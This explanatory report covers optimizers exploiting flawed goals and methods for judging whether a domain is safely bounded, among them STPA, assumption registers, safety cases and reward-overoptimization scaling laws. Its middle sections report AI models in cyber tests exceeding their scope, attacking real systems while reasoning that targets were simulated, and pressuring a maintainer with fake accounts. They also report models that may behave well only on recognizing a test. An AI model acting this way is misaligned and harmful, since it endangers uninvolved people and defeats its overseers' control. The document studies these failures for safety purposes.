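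Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all the reported products and concluded that none was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds. They also judged that automatic fitting of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable, and found other errors in the analysis.

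Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, agreed that a person could analyze the patterns better than the software had, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The two sides are partly talking about different achievements. The robots planned and carried out hundreds of steps of chemistry, and a laboratory that makes known materials on request is useful. But the critics have a strong case against calling the materials "novel", because that claim depended on the software's analysis of the patterns, which both sides consider weak.

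The A-Lab's procedure gives such errors extra influence. The laboratory kept trying new recipes for a target until the software reported that more than half the product was the desired compound. It tried again after a wrongly reported failure but moved on after a wrongly reported success, so the final list of successes would collect errors in the laboratory's favor, much as in the optimizer's curse. A chemist reviewing each pattern might have caught these errors, but would have slowed a process meant to be fast.

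### Security tests with an open boundary

Some of the most serious failures concern permitted actions. Evaluators measure a model's hacking ability with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model must retrieve secret data, the flag, from a target in a simulated network. They switch off the safeguards that public versions of the model have, to find out the most it can do. The exercise is acceptable only if the model can affect nothing outside the simulated network.

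In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during such exercises. In each incident, the models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which systems were in scope, presumably because nobody expected a model to reach any others.

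Anthropic studied three of the four closely. Its researchers restarted the models partway through each record, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether the models would act differently.

| Model | What it stated about its surroundings | What the reruns found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real | Clearer evidence made little difference; only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
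| An internal research model | They were a replica of the whole internet | It had stopped on realizing its mistake, but continued in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that belonged to the exercise, since it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name | It attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorized it |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first disclosed these three incidents on July 30. Anthropic initially considered them closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, but it later withdrew this view. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task. The evidence was clear enough, but the model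 interpreted it differently while pursuing the flag. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and describes the willingness to continue despite possible harm as recklessness.

In the assessment, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The models were optimizing the score they had been given, in an environment that allowed more actions than its designers knew about.

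A different kind of boundary failed in a separate incident at UK AISI in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given its models access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organizations. In the worst of these, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

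According to Cyber Daily, the testers had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution. The testers had also not thought it necessary to forbid such tactics, because the models' training was supposed to rule them out, so they relied on the models' own judgement instead.

### What the British replay found

In October 2026, UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), which investigated whether Mythos 5 had been mistaken about its target. The team recreated the situation with a simulator in place of the internet. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The team edited the summary just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

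After about four of these edits, Mythos 5, when asked directly, usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the team added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a prohibition would normally be in the main instructions, where it might have more effect.

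The team also counted bad arguments. Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the team found, from any model, favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had merely been confused, some of these arguments should have favored the opposite conclusion.

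A larger experiment tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often they tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
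| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate fell in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 but rose with each new OpenAI model. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but it stopped mostly because it ran into obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

Both trends are hard to interpret. The later Claude models may have behaved well because they recognized the test. They suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network. Anthropic's newer models did worse in the company's own recreation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful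 action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent, in every case after stating that the environment was simulated.

### Set-up errors or a pattern

Nearly all of these cases arguably come from mistakes in setting up the task. The kernel benchmark needed two steps in the opposite order, the polygon verifier needed exact arithmetic, and the security exercises needed their internet connection closed. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The programmer Simon Willison found the British incident entirely unsurprising because the testers had allowed internet access and disabled the safeguards. *EvilGenie* also supports this explanation, since agents exploited scores most where the problems were defective. The four incidents that Anthropic assessed all came from one partner's environments, so they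 are not independent failures.

The reply explains each case well, but it does less to explain why there are so many. Skilled teams with a strong interest in getting the score right made these mistakes, and some had read about earlier ones. Different groups found different faults in the same kernel benchmark. Järviniemi and colleagues point to further security incidents with models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. If 16 percent of tasks can be exploited, as in the June 2026 audit, the chance that 20 tasks chosen at random are all sound is

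0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03.

A developer who can fix any fault within an hour of hearing about it will still nearly always start with some.

Both replies are partly right. Repairs work, and a simple checker that many people use for years can become very reliable, as proof kernels have. But most tasks for AI optimizers are new, and developers have good reason, based on the record, to expect an undiscovered fault in a new task. The replays also count against the view that only the set-up was to blame. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm, but it would not have changed a model that carried on after recording in its own notes that the target was a real person.

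The measured rate of such failures depends almost entirely on which runs are counted. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no incident of similar severity beyond the four, but very few of those transcripts can have combined a hacking task, an open connection and no solution within reach. In UK AISI's 43 runs, which did combine them, Mythos 5 went out of bounds about one time in five.

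## Judging a domain before the optimizer starts

A developer who wants to run an optimizer without approving each step has to decide in advance whether the problem is closed enough. Some writers on AI safety think that almost no real problem is closed enough, at least for an AI much more capable than people. Others think that even very capable AI can work safely on bounded tasks.

### Rich domains

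The pessimistic view starts from the idea of a *rich domain*, which meets two conditions relative to human intelligence. It has too many strategies, with too little pattern among them, for people to find all the best ones. What people know about the domain also doesn't let them easily prove that a given event can't happen or that a given goal is out of reach.

The usual examples form a spectrum from closed to open: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet, and the real world. A logical game consists only of its rules. Real-world tic-tac-toe is more open than logical Go because its players and board are physical, and most physical things affect many others. Someone determined to win a real game of chess could annoy, drug or shoot the opponent, bribe the referees, secretly switch pieces, or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent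 look like a cheat. A computer might use badly designed circuits as a radio and connect to a nearby wireless network. This is plausible because Layzell's evolved transistor circuits picked up radio waves from computers in the same laboratory.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, discusses agents whose strategies people can't foresee. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, so people can contain it as long as it can't act outside the game. At the other extreme, an agent may know facts that people don't. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to bring in river water, but not a drawing of an air conditioner.

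The claim that almost all real domains are rich is vague, so its supporters have offered a more precise one. If a superintelligence can do more than report whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory, they would assume at least a one in three chance that people can't contain it in this sense. That risk is far too high if failure would be catastrophic. But the estimate is subjective, and it concerns superintelligence, which is very different from a program that adjusts a building's thermostats.

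The condition about proof matters more for closure than the one about search. Nobody can list the best games of chess, but anyone who knows the rules can prove that a bishop never leaves squares of its starting color. A controller that sets three temperatures once an hour, each to one of ten values, has 1,000 choices an hour and 10⁷² possible sequences in a day, far too many to check. An engineer can still rule out frozen pipes in all of them with a switch that cuts the power when the temperature nears freezing, provided the switch works.

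### Bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that strong optimization can make AI systems safer. Engineers optimize race cars for speed and buses for carrying passengers, so neither can do the other's job. Similarly, abilities that a task doesn't require use computing power, so an optimizer that must account for that use will leave them out. Drexler expects this to reduce risk when the goal is limited in space, time and scope, and the score includes a penalty for resource use and side effects. Developers can also limit a system they don't understand by limiting its inputs, because a component can't pass on information it never had.

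The same pressure removed the middle bar of the three-bar truss, and Drexler expects it to remove dangerous abilities too. But a designer can penalize only the side effects they think of. Drexler suggests using AI models that predict what people would approve of. This should help with effects that people would recognize as harmful, but less with effects nobody expected, such as the swaying of the Millennium Bridge. The argument also fits systems built for one task better than it fits most current agents. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems were general models working on a narrow exercise.

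Supporters of *bounded AI*, a proposal from early 2025, would limit the abilities themselves. They want systems that are very useful but demonstrably unable to cause a catastrophe, and that people can interrupt in time. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They accept that developers must know a domain well to set such limits, which rules out poorly understood domains where mistakes could do great harm. They also warn that in some fields, such as medical research, the useful abilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. They drew some encouragement from how uneven the abilities of AI models were at the time, but there is less reason for it now that general models prove theorems, write simulation code and break into computer networks.

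Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* offers the more general hypothesis that very powerful optimizers can be safe if they can optimize only some aspects of the world. Dovetail compares this to electricity, which people use safely in enormous quantities because they know how to keep it in wires. Thompson's evolved circuit fits the comparison poorly, because some of its cells influenced the output without a wire to carry the signal. Small leaks rarely matter in ordinary wiring, but an optimizer may exploit them.

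The main question is whether anyone can establish closure for a particular optimizer and tolerance for harm. If so, a domain that is open to a superintelligence may still be closed to a modest program. The pessimists' best reply is that the optimizer may not stay modest, and that we can infer little about a much stronger optimizer from a list of what a weak one can do. Establishing closure in this way seems possible for a program that adjusts four numbers in a well-understood machine, but the pessimists are closer to the truth about an agent that writes its own code and has a network connection. A judgement of closure should therefore name the optimizer and the tolerance it applies to.

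### The outcome that matters

Judging a domain takes six steps. The developer states the outcome that matters, lists the channels between the optimizer and the world, and records every assumption with its evidence. The developer then asks who or what will adapt to the optimizer, looks for slow effects, and gives the whole list to an outsider to challenge. No established method covers all six steps, but safety engineers have tools for most of them.

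Suppose an AI tunes the cooling plant of an office building. *Chillers* cool water, pumps send it around the building, and fans on each floor blow air across the cold pipes. A cooling tower on the roof gets rid of the heat by evaporating water. The AI controls the temperatures of the chilled water and the tower water, the speed of the pumps and the number of chillers running. Its score is the plant's electricity use, which it has to reduce while keeping the room sensors' readings between 21 and 25°C.

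The owner wants people to stay healthy and comfortable, the equipment to last, and the building as a whole to use less energy. The score measures none of these directly. Writing these aims down first lets the owner notice later if the score has improved but the aims have not been met.

A system can also do what its owner wants and still harm somebody. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes AI developers for equating safety with meeting their intentions. The developers of an automated car may intend it to get into the correct lane for a turn, but a separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make other road users brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared.

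The developer also has to decide whose losses count. Bacteria from a cooling tower can infect people in the street who have no connection with the building. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed an AI coding agent used inside a company. They counted only the company's losses to keep the analysis manageable, but noted that the theft of a model could also harm society. That choice is reasonable as long as the analysis records it.

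A limited target helps too. If the owner asks for a 10 percent saving instead of the lowest possible use, the AI can stop before it reaches extreme settings, where the model is least reliable.

### Channels between the optimizer and the world

The cooling AI acts through its four settings, but it also writes log files, sends alarms to staff and has an account on the building's network. Sensors, weather forecasts, staff overrides and software updates affect it. A complete list of these channels includes ones that nobody intended to use, such as the network account.

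The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which gives this search a structure. It treats accidents as failures of control, whereas older methods look for broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can happen even when every component in a control loop works properly.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what gives each command, what receives it, and what feedback comes back. For every command, they look for four kinds of *unsafe control action*. The table shows all four for the cooling plant's command to start a second chiller.

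| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The command doesn't come when needed | A server room overheats on a hot afternoon |
| The command comes when it does harm | Two chillers run at low load and keep switching off and on |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The chiller starts before its pump, and still water freezes inside it |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The chiller stops after five minutes and soon has to start again |

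The analysts then work out why each of these might happen and write requirements to prevent it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labor-intensive and dependent on experts. Analysts use STPA mainly in fields such as aviation, where lives are at stake.

Analysts of trained controllers have to rely more on experiments because they can't find the reason for a command by inspecting the neural network. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divided a simulated delivery drone's mission into three phases and reported results for one of them, flying around a tree. The drone always succeeded in still air and in wind of 2.25 meters per second. Its success rate fell to 95 percent at 4.5 meters per second, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded 90 percent of the time.

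Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 meters per second, around obstacles like those in its training. That limit looks generous. If the 95 percent success rate came from 20 flights, as several of their other results did, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 20 percent. Even in still air, where every flight counted as a success, the drone sometimes passed closer to the tree than the required 25 centimeters.

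People belong in the diagram as well. For the coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues drew three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself. In one of the unsafe control actions, the safety team correctly ordered the agent shut down, but the order came too late to prevent the damage because either the approval procedure was slow or the warning was late. Carlucci and colleagues also analyzed AI companies' published safety frameworks and found that they named someone with authority to extend an AI system's use but nobody with authority to cut it back. The companies may have given someone that authority without saying so publicly.

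### The assumption register

An *assumption register* lists the assumptions behind a problem statement. Each entry gives the evidence for an assumption, the range over which it holds, and the observation that would show it to be false. The entry should also include the conditions under which the evidence was gathered, because an accurate measurement can still mislead, as the Comet's fatigue test did.

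Some assumptions fail without warning, as the one about crowds on the Millennium Bridge did. If the developer can't name a warning sign that would appear in time to act, the register should record that, because nobody can rely on monitoring to catch the error.

Makers of automated vehicles already write down validity ranges in a standard form, the *operational design domain*, which lists the conditions they designed a system for, such as the roads, weather and times of day. The idea has spread to other fields. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) quotes a version from the European aviation regulator. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 German specification for AI in railways, in which the listed conditions also determine what a system must sense to detect that it has left them. Khlaaf proposes the same approach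 for general AI models, arguing that nobody can assess their risks without first saying what they are for.

A single limit can fit some situations poorly. *When and How Severely* (2026) studied how sensor noise affected an AI driving model and found that one overall limit was too strict for four of six scenarios. The conditions people name also don't always match conditions in the data a model receives. Drivers know what "light fog" means, but the term covers a wide range of images.

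Developers can derive a system's operating conditions from data instead of from experts' descriptions, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes. The resulting boundary is precise, but it covers only the quantities that were measured. Either method can miss some conditions, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concedes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation.

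### What adapts and what builds up

Most models are built as if everything outside the optimizer will carry on as before. In the office building, people who feel too warm will bring in desk fans, prop doors open or turn down their own thermostats. Staff who trust the AI will check the plant less often. The developer should ask what each person and each other automatic system affected by the optimizer would do differently.

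Carlucci and colleagues looked for such changes around the coding agent with a second technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). It examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into a hazard without anything failing. They identified four ways in which good safeguards might weaken:

- Staff grant exceptions, drop alarms that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same time.
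- A new model arrives, but the monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the tests and documentation that people use to judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and tend to check the code against that explanation.

They based this on public documents and did not observe anyone at work, so these are possibilities to check at a real company.

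Slow effects are hard to notice because each day looks much like the one before. If a cooling plant loses 0.1 percent of its efficiency every day, variation from the weather hides the daily loss, but after a year the plant has lost 31 percent. A developer can search for such effects by asking what each action uses up and what it allows to accumulate. For a chiller, these include starts and stops, dirt in the pipes and wear. For the coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to the rules, the delay between an alarm and a response, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer.

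### An outsider's attack

The people who wrote the problem statement are badly placed to see what it omits. Outsiders who live with a system often know things its designers don't. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), participants helped map algorithms that public bodies use, and their maps informed a full STPA. In the cooling plant, a cleaner may know which rooms smell damp.

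A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It gives an outsider something definite to challenge. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They complain that safety cases for advanced AI tend to argue, just before release, that the developer has found no dangerous behavior. An aircraft engine, they write, is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests before release are only one part of the argument.

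Critics think safety cases encourage developers to argue for a conclusion when they should be collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues agree that a bad safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already taken. They propose starting the case at the beginning of development and collecting evidence about risks as the work proceeds.

Recording doubts also makes it harder to write a safety case that merely reassures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0, in which every known reason to doubt a claim, or *defeater*, goes into the case. The developer has to refute each defeater, change the system or accept the remaining risk. The paper also recommends bringing in challengers from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws.

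Barrett and colleagues also tried to put numbers on confidence. In a fragment with only seven components, 95 percent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

If a register has 40 independent entries and all of them must hold, each would need to be about 99.9 percent likely to hold. Few assumptions about a real plant deserve that much confidence. The result is less discouraging if one entry can fail without doing much harm, or if several independent arguments support the same conclusion.

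Two reviewers who work separately can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose one lists 20 assumptions, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's entries, so those 15 are probably about half of all the assumptions, which suggests a total of

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers found 25, leaving about five unlisted. The number unlisted is probably higher, because reviewers with similar training overlook the same things, as the three who approved the Tacoma Narrows design did. An AI can add candidates with little effort. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest ways losses could happen, but warned that its suggestions may skew which ones people consider.

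### A register for the cooling plant

The entries below are invented, but they show the level of detail that is useful.

| Assumption | Evidence | Validity range | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room sensors show how warm people feel | Hand measurements in 12 rooms for a week in May | Mild weather, normal occupancy | Complaints from rooms with normal readings |
| The plant's meter covers all the electricity its settings affect | Wiring plans | Chillers, pumps and tower only | Use on the office floors rises as the plant's falls |
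| The chilled water removes enough moisture from the air | Records from two summers | Water at 6 to 8°C | Indoor humidity above 60 percent |
| Extra starts do not wear out the chillers | Maker's limit on starts per hour | Effect over several years unknown | Stronger vibration, or more starts per week than before |
| Water treatment controls bacteria in the tower | Monthly laboratory tests | Temperatures and flows of the past two years | Rising counts, which could go unseen for a month |
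| The AI can change only four settings | Check of its account's permissions | Current software version | Any other change under its account |
| Tenants will behave as they did last year | None | None | Desk fans, propped doors, changed thermostats |

The humidity entry needs the closest attention because the AI can improve its score by leaving the range where the entry is valid. Suppose each extra degree of water temperature saves 3 percent of the chillers' electricity. Raising the water from 7 to 12°C would then save about 14 percent, but the evidence covers only the first degree. Nearly four fifths of the expected saving would depend on an assumption that nobody has checked.

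The entry about the meter shows how the AI could exploit its score. Warmer water makes the fans on the office floors use more electricity, and those fans are on the tenants' meters. The AI could therefore improve its score by shifting electricity use from the plant to the tenants, using only settings it is allowed to change. Adding the tenants' meters to the score would remove this particular fault.

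With this register, the owner has no good reason to let the AI use water warmer than 8°C. Before the AI uses even 6 to 8°C water, someone should deal with the bacteria entry, because an error there could kill people and the monthly tests might reveal it too late. The entry about tenants has no evidence, but a wrong guess would probably only reduce comfort and waste some electricity. Which entries to test first depends on both the possible harm and the weakness of the evidence.

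### What the method cannot find

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the international standard for this kind of problem in cars. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a car failing to recognize an object in unusual light, and notes that these hazards are particularly relevant to machine learning. The 2022 edition is still current, although ISO began considering a working draft of a second edition in July 2026.

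The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains that verification covers known unsafe scenarios, while validation looks for unsafe ones that engineers have not yet tested. A register mainly helps with known hazards. Someone can investigate a listed assumption even if the evidence for it is weak, but a missing assumption remains an unknown hazard.

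Field experience can limit the total risk from unknown hazards without identifying them. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, use the standard's example of automatic emergency brakes. The brakes should not activate by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If such collisions happen once every B kilometers on average, and mistakes happen at random at that same rate, the chance of driving a distance D without one is

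exp(−D / B).

This falls to 5 percent when D is three times B. If B were a million kilometers, the maker would need to drive three million without a mistake. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the distance and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

The calculation assumes a constant rate of mistakes. That is reasonable for brakes whose software doesn't change, but an optimizer that keeps searching may move into conditions that its past record doesn't cover.

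None of these methods guarantees a complete list of hazards. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts with the same sources to find different hazards, and Senczyszyn and colleagues warn that even systematic tests can miss rare cases. Deliberate evasion is another gap. FRAM is based on the assumption that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it isn't designed for an AI that works around its monitors. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but leaves cyberattacks to another standard. A developer of a capable agent therefore needs a separate security analysis.

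Some entries will be missing because nobody yet knows the relevant facts. In 2010, a programmer listing assumptions about computer memory was unlikely to think of writing that reading one row many times leaves its neighbors unchanged, and an outside reviewer probably wouldn't have added it either.

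## Testing whether the boundary holds

A register can contain only the assumptions somebody thought of. Experiments can sometimes expose the others, because a missing influence may show up as a result that doesn't fit the model. A developer can change the inputs around the optimum, rescore the winner in a second model, search for options on which two models disagree, and build the winner and test it. The developer can also raise the search effort in steps while tracking a measure the optimizer isn't given.

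### Small changes around the optimum

The easiest test is to change the winning option and its assumed conditions slightly and score it again. At a smooth optimum inside the permitted set, the slope of the score is zero, so a small error δ in a choice should lower the score by an amount proportional to δ². Halving the error should quarter the loss. If the loss is large and abrupt, the optimizer has probably found a narrow spike. The spike may be a fault in the model, and even if it is real, the design would be hard to build accurately enough to reach it. Where the optimum lies on a constraint, the developer should count how often the changed versions violate the constraint.

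The changes to the inputs should be about as large as the errors expected in use. Changing one input at a time is not enough, because a fault may appear only when particular inputs change together. With 20 uncertain inputs, there are 190 possible pairs. Random changes can miss a single harmful combination, so it helps to use a second optimizer to search for the most damaging change within the expected range of error.

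This test can't reveal anything the model leaves out, because the same model scores every variation. For example, no change to the static loads in the calculations for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have shown that its deck could oscillate.

### A second model

A second model, built by other people from different equations or data, can reveal errors in the first. The winner will usually score lower on the second model, and some drop is normal. In the earlier example of a thousand options whose errors were as large as their real differences, the winner scored 4.58 above average, of which 2.29 was error. A second model with independent errors would on average score it only 2.29 above average. This drop is due to the optimizer's curse, and the lower score is the better estimate.

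If the errors of the two models have a correlation r and the same spread, the expected second score is

2.29 + 2.29 r,

or about 3.44 when r is 0.5. When r is 1 the models agree completely and the check is worthless. Agreement is therefore reassuring only if the models could easily have disagreed.

Rescoring examines a single option. The developer can learn more by running an optimizer on the two models together, looking for the option that maximizes

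S₁(x) − S₂(x),

where S₁ is the score used in the real task and S₂ is the second model's score. It helps to consider only options with a high S₁, since those are the ones the real optimizer might choose. Each large gap gives the engineers a specific question to settle by measurement. At Sleipner A, a search of this kind with a finer model could have led them to the weak joint. The search finds nothing where both models have the same gap, just as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 gave no useful disagreement.

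### When the reference is wrong

When an agent's answer disagrees with an expert's, either could be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and compared their answers with those of the experts who had set the problems. At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several errors, but when Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, all of the disputed answers were right, and the agent scored 49 out of 50.

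A later automated analysis also found two *TheoPhysEval* questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, so the grading key had to allow for different choices. Expert re-grading in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) revealed broken evaluations among leading physics benchmarks as well.

A developer who trains an optimizer on a faulty key will reward wrong answers, so when an answer and the key disagree, it is worth checking both. But reviewing just the mismatches can only raise the score, because an answer that is wrong in the same way as the key is never rechecked. Rechecking a random sample of the matches would correct for this bias. In *TheoPhysEval* the bias is probably small, since the answers are numbers that are hard to guess and two separate calculations seldom produce the same wrong one.

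### Building the winner

Testing the actual object can expose it to influences that nobody modeled. The specimen has to be the optimized option itself, because a typical option lacks the errors that led the search to select the winner. Even a very similar specimen can mislead, as the Comet's test section did. NASA's tests of its optimized telescope brackets showed that the model had ranked their strengths wrongly, which testing a conventional bracket could not have shown.

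The tester should change the surroundings as well as the load, because a design may depend on something nearby, as some of Layzell's oscillators depended on a soldering iron. Loading a part until it breaks is also better than stopping at the required load, because it shows how much margin the part has and where it is weakest.

Testing a single specimen doesn't show how much copies vary, and a short test misses wear and rare events. If the developer runs the optimizer again and gets a different winner, the new one needs its own test.

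### Raising the search effort in steps

An optimizer's score that is a good guide under weak search can become a bad one as the search gets stronger. To find where this happens, the developer increases the search effort in stages and compares the score with a *held-out measure*, which is closer to the real goal and isn't used in the optimization.

Machine-learning researchers have long used a simple version of this test, stopping training when results on held-out data get worse. They had also often seen language models deteriorate when optimized too hard against a reward model, but collecting enough human ratings to measure this carefully was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized language models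 against those, and scored the results with the gold model.

One of their two methods was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10.0 for 60,000. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

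R(d) = d (α − β d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance it is back to zero, so the optimization has achieved nothing. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

For their other method, reinforcement learning, the formula has β ln d in place of β d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

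Independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the rise of the gold score, so a fall after the peak means the errors take a more harmful form. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a KL limit that is safe for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

The newest results deal with how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, for normally distributed true rewards,

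gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), more optimization can't raise this limit and may do harm. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of answers worth sampling grows in proportion to M.

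The peak gain grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons, M. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. That 500-fold increase in data raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent. For the smallest reward models, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, while M explained 57.1 percent. Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Both this experiment and the one from 2022 used a model in place of people, and neither could detect errors in the gold model.

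A developer shouldn't count on seeing a peak in the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training on legal reasoning in which the score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible shapes, including a decline followed by an improvement. It also points out that an error that adds the same amount to every option does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

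Choosing the stopping point from the held-out measure is also a mild form of optimization, so the measure's value at the apparent peak will tend to be slightly too high and should be checked on fresh data.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose the chosen option goes through n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

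p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred trials without a failure give a bound of 3 percent, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such trials. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating by AI models as lower bounds because its detector may miss some cases. If a detector catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

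Repairing a fault and restarting the count of trials can create false confidence. A system with a failure rate of 3/n has a 5 percent chance of passing n trials in a row, but if the repairs do nothing and the developer makes 20 attempts, it has a 64 percent chance of passing all n trials in at least one attempt.

New kinds of failure may also appear. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next trial will produce one. It is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 400 trials, the estimate is 12/400, or 3 percent.

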